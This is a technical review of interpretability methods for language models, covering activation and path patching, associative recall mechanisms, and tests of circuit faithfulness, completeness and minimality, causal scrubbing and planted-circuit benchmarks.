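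They then restored a group of heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. Recovery was 1.04 when they had replaced the name and 0.49 when they had added noise. The later heads, which copy a name to the output, normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the wrong one, and the patch did not repair this. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing the fact under study. They recommend replacing tokens wherever possible, because the model then processes a familiar kind of sentence.

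The result also depends on which token is replaced. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three main name-copying heads when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead. The second "John" determines which of the two names is correct, while the other two tokens supply the names for the heads to copy. A head that patching misses with one corrupted input may therefore be essential to a different part of the task.

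### Restoring a clean activation or inserting a corrupted one

The three runs above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising is the reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the right answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that these tests can give completely different results.

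Let components A and B both be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and let the output be 1 when the model gives the right answer. An AND gate outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. The table gives the recovery from restoring a clean value and the share of the clean result lost by inserting a corrupted one.

| Component changed | AND: recovery | AND: loss | OR: recovery | OR: loss |
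|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND gate, restoring A doesn't change the output because B is still corrupted, so a researcher who only restored single components would conclude that neither matters. Corrupting A in the OR gate doesn't change the output either, because B is still clean, so a researcher who only inserted corrupted activations one at a time would miss both components.

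Addition contains an AND of this kind. The leading 1 in 1001 requires both a carry from the units and a tens pair that passes it on. If the corrupted input is 545 + 441 = 0986, the units produce no carry, and the tens sum to 8, so they wouldn't pass one on. In a model that computes the carry correctly, restoring only one of these conditions can't bring back the leading 1. If the corrupted input is 550 + 441 instead, the tens still sum to 9, so restoring the units carry is enough. This is a practical reason to change as little of the input as possible when searching with denoising.

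The "backup" heads in GPT-2 small are an example of an OR. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found them in its study of indirect object identification. They copy the right name to the output mainly when researchers knock out the heads that usually do so. Backups tend to compensate only partly, so removing the main heads usually still reduces performance, but by less than it would without the backups.

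*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify connections. It adds a third gate, ADDER, in which the contributions sum. If A and B each supply half the output, restoring one recovers half and corrupting one loses half, so both directions find it. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER. The two directions need comparable thresholds, because if one test is stricter, some ADDER connections will look like ANDs or ORs.

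Denoising also favours late components, because a late activation contains the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already reflects what the head supplied. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing. Inserting corrupted activations into a clean run finds the head, the neuron and both words.

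### Patching a single connection

If patching a head changes the answer, the head may have affected it directly or through another head, and ordinary patching can't tell which. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It tests the connection from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver, in four runs:

1. Run the model on the altered input and save its activations.
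2. Run it on the original input and save its activations.
3. Run the original input again with the sender's output from run 1, while holding every other head at its output from run 2. Save the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the original input once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the one saved in run 3, and measure the output.

Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs stay open because the model recomputes the MLPs, so a "direct" route here can pass through MLPs but not through another head.

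Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the answer in GPT-2 small. They first took the final logits as the receiver and tried every head as the sender, with three random names in the altered sentence. Patching the direct connection from three of the heads greatly reduced the logit difference. Patching two others increased it, which means that those two normally weaken the model's preference for the right name. The three helpful heads attend to the right name and copy it. To find out what directs their attention, Wang and colleagues next took the queries of these three heads as the receiver. They found four earlier heads that steer this attention away from the repeated name.

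Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. The network computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$, in which the input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own label yields

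$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, we set $x_3$ to the corrupted input and keep the other three clean. If the output doesn't change, that connection doesn't matter for this pair of inputs, even if $f_0$ matters through its direct path.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the usual account of induction in a two-layer attention-only language model trained on web text. According to that account, an induction head's key depends on a previous-token head, while its query and value come straight from the tokens. The researchers corrupted all other paths into two induction heads and measured how well the modified model reproduced the original loss. The account scored 28.2%, where 0% is no better than treating the two heads as irrelevant and 100% is an exact match on every example.

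Adding paths through first-layer heads that read the token at their own position raised the score to 48.6%. Nearly all the improvement came from the queries and values. The score for the keys alone rose only from about 53% to 56%, which suggests that the induction heads also match on tokens further back than the preceding one. The connections in the textbook account exist in this model but explain only part of what its induction heads do on ordinary text.

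### Associative recall

Associative recall is a simple task that calls for something like induction. A prompt lists pairs of keys and values and then repeats one of the keys, and the model should give the matching value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3. In 2025, a group of researchers used this task to compare transformers with architectures that replace attention with ways of mixing information between positions that need less compute. Many of these architectures, including the prominent Mamba, are state-space models, which read tokens in order and summarise them in a fixed-size state. Hyena uses long convolutions, which are weighted sums over earlier positions.

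The researchers trained small models with two layers on prompts of 32 pairs. To corrupt a prompt, they changed the key. If the first C in the example becomes B, the prompt reads "A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 C" and the final C has no match. They then restored the clean input to the second layer at one position at a time. There are three positions of interest, and each would point to a different mechanism:

- Recovery at the key, the first C, would mean that the first layer has not yet passed on what matters about the key, so the second layer retrieves the answer on its own.
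- Recovery at the value, the 3, would mean that the first layer has already copied the key to the value's position. The second layer can then find the value that follows C, which is induction.
- Recovery at the query, the last C, would mean that the first layer has already looked up the answer and written it where the model needs it.

The table shows the likelihood of the right answer, in per cent, for models of width 256, where the width is the length of the residual stream vector. Recoveries are in brackets.

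| Run | Attention | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Corrupted | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Restored at the key | 5.3 (0.5%) | no recovery |
| Restored at the value | 100.0 (100%) | no recovery |
| Restored at the query | 4.3 (−0.5%) | 90.3 (100%) |

For attention, the recovery is $(5.3 - 4.8)/(100.0 - 4.8) = 0.005$ at the key, $(100.0 - 4.8)/(100.0 - 4.8) = 1$ at the value, and $(4.3 - 4.8)/(100.0 - 4.8) = -0.005$ at the query. For Mamba, the recovery at the query is $(90.3 - 4.9)/(90.3 - 4.9) = 1$.

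The two prompts differ only in the key, so anything the patch restores must come from the key. In the attention model, this information has reached the value's position by the start of the second layer, as induction predicts. In Mamba, it has already reached the query by then. The researchers called this direct retrieval because a single layer seemed to do the whole lookup.

Restoring the value alone worked, so the attention model does not need clean activations at both the key and the value, and there is no AND gate between those positions. There is also no OR gate between the value and the query, because restoring the query alone would have worked if it held a sufficient copy of the information. The three patches do not rule out a spare copy at some other position, such as the F or the 9. Testing for that would require inserting a corrupted activation at the value in a clean run.

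The small negative recovery at the query is probably not meaningful. Probability is a poor measure for finding components that hurt the answer, because it can't fall below zero. With a corrupted level of 4.8%, the lowest possible recovery is about −5%. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two harmful heads in GPT-2 small when they used probability, but found it with the logit difference.

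One-layer models provide an independent check. Induction by attention needs two layers, and one-layer attention models failed at associative recall. One-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy at width 256, slightly more than the 91.25% of the two-layer version. In three-layer models, Mamba and Hyena still tended to write the answer in the first layer, though some Mamba models used the last one. Attention models tended to write it in the second.

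### The same location with a different accuracy

Hyena also recovers at the query, but its likelihood reaches only 29.9%, compared with 90.3% for Mamba. The recovery formula hides this gap because it divides by each model's own difference between clean and corrupted runs. A model that is right a third of the time can have a recovery of 100%. Recovery at the query shows where the information is when the second layer begins, but doesn't measure how reliably the first layer retrieved it.

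Patching the input to the second layer treats the whole first layer as one step, so it shows little about how that layer retrieves the value. The researchers first concluded that Mamba had no intermediate step, but they revised this after patching inside the layer. A Mamba layer includes a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few tokens before it, followed by a state-space part. Patching the short convolutions separately gave evidence that Mamba does perform induction. The convolution links the key to the value that follows it, and the state-space part then uses that link. Because both steps happen inside one layer, patching between layers correctly showed the finished answer at the query but missed the intermediate step.

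Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, give an explicit circuit of this kind for a simplified one-layer Mamba without nonlinearities. The convolution pairs each token $x_t$ with its predecessor $x_{t-1}$. The state-space part stores the current token under the previous one and, when it reads a query, looks for stored tokens whose predecessor matches it. If every token has its own perpendicular unit vector, the output is

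$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau \,\langle x_{\tau-1}, x_t \rangle,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product, equal to 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. At the final C of "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the only earlier token with C as its predecessor is 3, so every other term vanishes and the output is 3.

Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, so their vectors are not exactly perpendicular and the wrong pairs add some interference. Koren and colleagues show that the chance of a correct answer depends on the width of the embedding and the size of the state. Two models with this circuit could therefore have very different accuracies. Koren and colleagues also projected a trained model's compressed state back onto the vocabulary, and the result approximately matched the key–value pairs in the prompt. This supports the proposed storage scheme in Mamba, but it does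 not explain Hyena's low score, since Hyena works differently.

Another way to study the convolution is to train models without it. In the 2025 comparison, Mamba failed to learn associative recall without a short convolution, and accuracy jumped when the convolution's length increased from one token to two, the minimum that gives a position access to the previous token. A short convolution is not sufficient, though, because Hyena also has one.

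In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) added or removed only the convolution in one-layer models of about 29,000 parameters, keeping the state size fixed. With 32 pairs to remember, the convolution raised accuracy from 0.151 to 0.592 in a model based on Mamba-2. It raised accuracy from 0.518 to 0.983 in a model that uses the delta rule, which replaces a key's old value when it writes a new one.

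Those gains depend partly on how well each model trains. Boesch and Wee report that Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, recovered much of Mamba's recall without the convolution by tuning the learning rate. In Boesch and Wee's own tests, a better learning rate brought the delta-rule model to 0.870 without the convolution and 0.999 with it, shrinking the gap to 0.13, but the Mamba-2 model never got above 0.172 without the convolution.

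To find out what the convolution does in a trained Mamba, we have to intervene on that model, as patching does, rather than retrain it without the convolution. A model trained without one can learn another way to reach the answer, so good accuracy would not show that an ordinary Mamba doesn't use its convolution. Poor accuracy could mean that the architecture needs a convolution to learn the task, but it would not show what the convolution does after training.

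### Recall in a tree

In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, so a model could solve the task with a mechanism that works only for neighbouring tokens. Associative Treecall tests for this by using a random grammar to generate the sequence. Each grammar rule produces a group of symbols and makes one at the edge of the group the parent of the others. In these experiments, the parent is the last symbol in the group. The query is a symbol from the sequence, and the answer is its parent. The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so copying the next token is not a general solution.

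The patching results closely resembled those for the simpler task. Attention again recovered at the value, which here is the parent, so attention can link a key to a value that is not next to it. Patching between layers again showed that Mamba used direct retrieval. With a large vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, however, the direct-retrieval models tended to perform the lookup in the second layer, so the recovery moved from the query to the key. Unlike on the simpler task, Mamba without the short convolutions could learn the kind of induction that attention uses, so the same architecture does not always learn the same mechanism.

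Accuracy on the tree task is weaker evidence of induction than accuracy on the original task. With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, a one-layer attention model reached 74.69% at width 256, compared with 96.25% for two layers. The one-layer model can't have used the two-layer induction mechanism, so the regularities of the grammar probably make many answers easy to guess.

The researchers also held out 20% of the possible query–answer pairs from training. A two-layer attention model of width 256 got 95.62% of the familiar pairs right but only 68.12% of the held-out ones. For most architectures, including attention, patching indicated largely the same mechanism for both kinds of pair. The exception was BaseConv, a convolutional model, which showed much less induction on the held-out pairs. The attention model therefore seems to route information the same way for both, and the 27-point drop in accuracy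 must have a cause that can't be identified from where the information is.

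## Testing the proposed circuit as a whole

Patching tests activations and connections a few at a time, but a proposed circuit is a claim about how a whole set of them works together. Researchers test this claim by keeping the circuit, ablating everything outside it and comparing the result with the full model. In their 2022 study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues used three criteria for this comparison: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

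### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers when everything outside $C$ is ablated, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with a further set of components $K$ ablated.

- A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Many papers report the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$ as a percentage instead.
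- It is complete if $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
- It is minimal if, for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one is enough to produce a logit difference of 4. $C_1$ is faithful, since $F(C_1) = F(M) = 4$. But it is incomplete, because ablating $C_1$ leaves the full model's logit difference at 4 while removing every component of the circuit. The two circuits together are complete. They are also minimal, even though removing one component changes nothing while the other circuit is intact. Every component of $C_1$ becomes essential once $C_2$ is ablated, which is why the definition of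 minimality allows another set to be ablated first.

Some researchers use "completeness" for a narrower test. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and looked for the neurons behind single predictions. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons kept 95% of the probability of "eat" when all other neurons were set to zero. Setting those 11 to zero instead left 20%. They call the 20% figure completeness. This test roughly corresponds to choosing $K = C$ in the definition above, so it would reveal a full spare copy of the circuit but could miss a backup for one part of it.

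### Why matching accuracy is not enough

A circuit can have the same accuracy as the model without behaving like it. For example, if each gets 90% of inputs right but they make mistakes on entirely different inputs, their answers differ on 20% of inputs and the circuit reproduces none of the model's errors.

Average logit differences can hide the same problem. If the model's logit difference is 3 on every input, and the circuit's is 6 on half of them and 0 on the other half, the averages match perfectly. A stricter measure compares the two on each input $x$ before averaging. Writing $f$ for the logit difference on one input, we have

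$$\mathbb{E}_x\,|f(M(x)) - f(C(x))| \;\ge\; |F(M) - F(C)|.$$

In this example the left side is 3 and the right side is 0.

Even an input-by-input comparison may not distinguish a circuit that counts parentheses from a model that checks nesting on Li and colleagues' ordinary parenthesis strings. The test also needs inputs such as `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not properly nested.

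### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small uses a simple algorithm to choose "Mary" over the repeated "John": find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Their proposed circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups.

Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", where they attend to the first one and record that the name has appeared before. Previous-token heads and induction heads supply the same kind of signal by another route. These three groups contain nine heads. Wang and colleagues had traced the next three groups with path patching. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject) use this signal to steer attention away from "John", three name movers copy "Mary", and two negative name movers work against the name movers. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers limit the loss when the model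 is wrong.

The seventh group consists of the backup heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then added to the circuit the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the knockout. Before the knockout, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the subject. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to compensate for missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but they did not test this.

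The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that, which makes the circuit 87% faithful. Every head also passed the minimality test because, for some choice of $K$, removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original. For several heads, though, the effect was small.

Completeness was harder to establish. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the model. But when they built subsets one component at a time, always adding the component that widened the gap most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something that can matter a great deal when parts of the model are removed. The subsets built this way mixed heads from several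 groups, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what they had in common.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a naive circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But knocking out whole groups of heads or random subsets showed that the naive circuit was much less complete, although the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

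The 87% also covers less than it may seem to. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place, and the model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first. The logit difference also compares only the two names. The model preferred the right name to the repeated one on 99.3% of prompts, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The score therefore covers how GPT-2 small chooses between the names, but not how it decides that a name should come next.

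### How the choice of ablation moves the score

Running a circuit alone requires replacing the outputs of the model's other components. The simplest method is zero ablation, which sets those outputs to zero, but a component's output is seldom zero in normal use. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that if performance drops, the component could have been important or the zeros could have disrupted later layers.

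Mean ablation removes what varies across the inputs used for the average and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which removed information about which name was repeated and kept the grammar. Resample ablation, which patches in the activation from one other input, keeps activations realistic but can introduce evidence for another answer.

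*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much the choice of ablation method can matter in a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, which had to name an athlete's sport from three options. With the whole model mean-ablated, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resample ablation, it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport.

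Researchers must also choose whether to ablate nodes (whole components) or edges (the connections between them). If they ablate only the nodes outside a circuit, all connections among the remaining nodes stay active, including those the circuit omits. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated the omitted connections instead, the median score rose from about 87% to well over 100%. With only its specified connections, the circuit therefore favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the omitted connections must, on balance, weaken that preference.

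Miller and colleagues found that several other details moved the score of this same circuit:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, clearly so for nodes |
| More sentences in the average used for mean ablation | Higher |
| Prompts in which the right name comes second instead of first | Higher |
| Averaging each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

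Averaging before dividing matters because the model's logit difference is very small on some prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 86%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75%, 75% and 1,000%, which average 383%.

There is no standard procedure. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that they all used different ones. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so there is no single correct score. Under zero ablation, the circuit must make the model output a name as well as determine the right one, while under mean ablation it only has to determine the right name once the model is going to output one. This is a good reason to use different methods, provided that researchers state which question they are asking.

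Scores vary widely between prompts even when the method stays the same. For the indirect-object circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Small denominators account for some of the extremes, but the wide middle range suggests that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. This is a more serious problem for a claim about accuracy than the disagreement between methods, because accuracy counts individual answers.

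### Random circuits and statistical tests

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without scores for other circuits. Researchers usually compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. In Quirke and colleagues' addition model, random sets of 48 nodes retained none of the model's accuracy. Passing this test shows that the chosen components matter, but the test is easy to pass. If a task needs 20 particular connections, and a random circuit has a 90% chance of including each one, only about 12% of random circuits will contain all 20.

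Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues made the baseline harder in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by using larger random circuits, which they built from random paths between the input and the output. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for "greater than" were both more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The "greater than" task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" so that the second year is later than the first.

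They also devised three stricter tests that do not use random circuits of this kind as the standard:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as to score below it.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's score on an input should say nothing about the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing a connection from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

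| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (toy transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Program documentation (toy transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed the minimality test contained many unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head mattered. They tested heads instead of connections, and could first knock out other heads that might compensate for the one being tested.

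The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that falls short by a tiny amount on every input fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no evidence of a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one.

Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by. When they used activations from corrupted inputs, knocking out either GPT-2 circuit did more harm than knocking out the entire model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

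### Causal scrubbing

All these tests ask whether a researcher has found the right components. They don't check the explanation of what each component computes. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Scrubbing*, proposed a way to test both at once. The researcher first writes the explanation as a small program and states which part of the model carries out each step. The test then works backwards from the model's output:

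1. For a component that the explanation treats as important, pick another random input on which the corresponding step of the program gives the same result.
2. Replace the component's activation with the one it would have on that other input, and repeat the procedure for everything that feeds into it.
3. For components that the explanation treats as irrelevant, use the activation from any random input.

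If the explanation is right, none of these replacements should affect performance. For example, if a head only checks whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, its activation on `(())` should be interchangeable with its activation on `))((`.

Chan and colleagues tried this on a three-layer transformer that classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced with 99.99% accuracy. They believed three heads directly affected the output. Two checked that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and began with an opening one, and the third checked the nesting, reading from right to left. They scored each explanation by the share of the model's performance it recovered, where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with the correct labels shuffled.

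| What the explanation specified | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads compute | 93% |
| The same, and where the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, and where the nesting head gets its information | 84% |
| All of the above | 72% |

The explanation did worse as it became more precise, which indicates errors in the details. An earlier version, in which the counting heads ignored the first symbol, recovered 88%, compared with 93% for the corrected version. The two versions differ on few random strings, so a wrong description can still score well if it usually agrees with the right one.

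The 72% is also less impressive than it looks, because it corresponds to a loss of 1.22. A model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the actual share of balanced strings, would have had a loss of just 0.57. The scale is lenient because shuffling the labels of a very confident model produces a loss of 4.30. An explanation can also have a poor loss but good accuracy. The one that covered the inputs of the counting heads had a loss of 0.56, hardly better than the constant guess, but it classified 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

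Causal scrubbing, like path patching, showed that the textbook account of induction is incomplete. In a two-layer attention-only model, the account recovered 35% of the loss on text where induction was likely to help. Adding pathways for information to flow through raised this to 86%.

One of the developers of causal scrubbing later wrote that they did not really know what such percentages meant, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Causal scrubbing is more useful for comparing two versions of an explanation than for deciding whether one is good enough. Even in such comparisons, an explanation that leaves out a harmful interaction between components can score higher than one that includes it. Chan and colleagues proposed letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this would lower its score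 most.

### Models with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so a high score can't confirm that a method has found it. One solution is to build models whose circuit is known exactly. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. However, in *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note that most of the weights and activations in these compiled models are zero, so a method that works on them might not work on a trained network.

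Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain a chosen circuit. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Training rewarded each model for giving the right answers. It also required the output to change as the program predicted when the researchers swapped an activation inside the circuit, and to stay the same when they swapped one outside it. Without this last requirement, components outside the circuit still affected the answers, even though those inside it behaved as planned.

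Even in these models, zero ablation could mislead. With mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, components outside it did too. This is probably because training allowed those outside components to contribute a constant amount, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation preserves.

The usual score for recovery is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect recovery scores 1. Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on 16 of their models. The best was ACDC, which ablates connections one by one and discards those that hardly affect the output. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was faster and statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. It estimates the effect of each patch from the model's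 gradients at several points between two inputs. Plain attribution patching, which uses one gradient, did poorly.

Even when a model is compiled from a known program, which connections count as its true circuit depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled model that reports what proportion of the symbols so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the symbols, which are the same for every input. This connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but is unnecessary under resample ablation, which preserves it. An earlier evaluation had used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth while searching with resample ablation, and none of its three search methods fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

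Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a larger benchmark that includes language models of up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-2 small, the only one in the range of small models, can do just one of its tasks well, indirect object identification. They define faithfulness relative to an empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which everything is ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

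where $m$ is a logit difference. They then measure the gap between $f$ and 1 at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combine the results into a circuit–model distance. Zero is ideal, and a circuit that outperforms the model is penalised just like one that falls short. They also trained a model with a planted indirect-object circuit to measure recovery.

| Method | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC on the planted circuit (higher is better) |
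|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, resample ablation | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, yet it ranked the planted connections worse than chance. The poor ranking does not show that its GPT-2 circuits are wrong, because the two results come from different models. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. The method tests each connection separately, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination. The results do show that a method can find faithful circuits in one model and fail to find a known circuit for the same task in another.

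The distance depends little on very small circuits, because 80% of it comes from sizes between 20% and 100% of the connections. The formula gives the random score of 0.75 if random circuits recover nothing even with half the model's connections. The best recovery score in this small, single-task model is 0.81, which is well above chance but far from perfect. Gupta and colleagues regard such models as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a large language model.

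### What to ask for, and in what order

Anyone checking whether a circuit explains a model's accuracy can save effort by starting with the tests whose failure would make the others pointless.

1. Ask what the circuit is supposed to do, which parts of the model the researchers left intact, and what they put in place of the rest. If the claim is about connections, they should have ablated connections.
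2. Ask for the circuit's accuracy and for its agreement with the model on each input, including the inputs that the model gets wrong. An average logit difference does not replace either of these.
3. Ask how random circuits of the same size did, and how a simple circuit built from the most obvious components did. If the simple one does just as well, faithfulness is no reason to prefer the more elaborate one.
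4. Ask for completeness, with a deliberate search for damage that the circuit and the model respond to differently. Random subsets are not enough, as the indirect-object circuit showed.
5. Ask for minimality after completeness, because a component that looks useless may be a backup.
6. If the researchers say what each component computes, ask for causal scrubbing or a similar test of that description, with the loss and accuracy of a constant guess alongside.
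7. If an algorithm found the circuit, ask how well it recovers planted circuits under the same kind of ablation.

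## When the tests give the wrong answer

Some of these tests can give a clear but wrong result. For example, a patch can change a model's answer through a route the model never normally uses, and two circuits that share almost no connections can both pass as the explanation of the same behaviour.

### Patching a direction that the model does not use

The patches described so far replace a component's whole activation. But a model can spread one fact over many neurons, as a direction in the space of activations, so researchers also patch single directions. Let $a$ be the activation they want to change, $a'$ the activation on another input, and $v$ a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

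$$a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)\,v,$$

which takes the component along $v$ from the other input and leaves everything else alone. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the $v$ whose patch best changes the answer in the intended way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and output $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

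If we now patch from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which has no component along the third unit, the hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. Variation in the disconnected first unit has activated the dormant second one. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the signal.

This can easily happen in transformer MLPs. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the indirect-object task. They searched the MLP in layer 8 (counting from zero), which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a 100% reduction in the logit difference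 means the model no longer prefers either name.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, part the name movers can't read removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

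The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the entire MLP has no useful effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. It also closely matches the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, and the S-inhibition heads write to it, as expected from the circuit.

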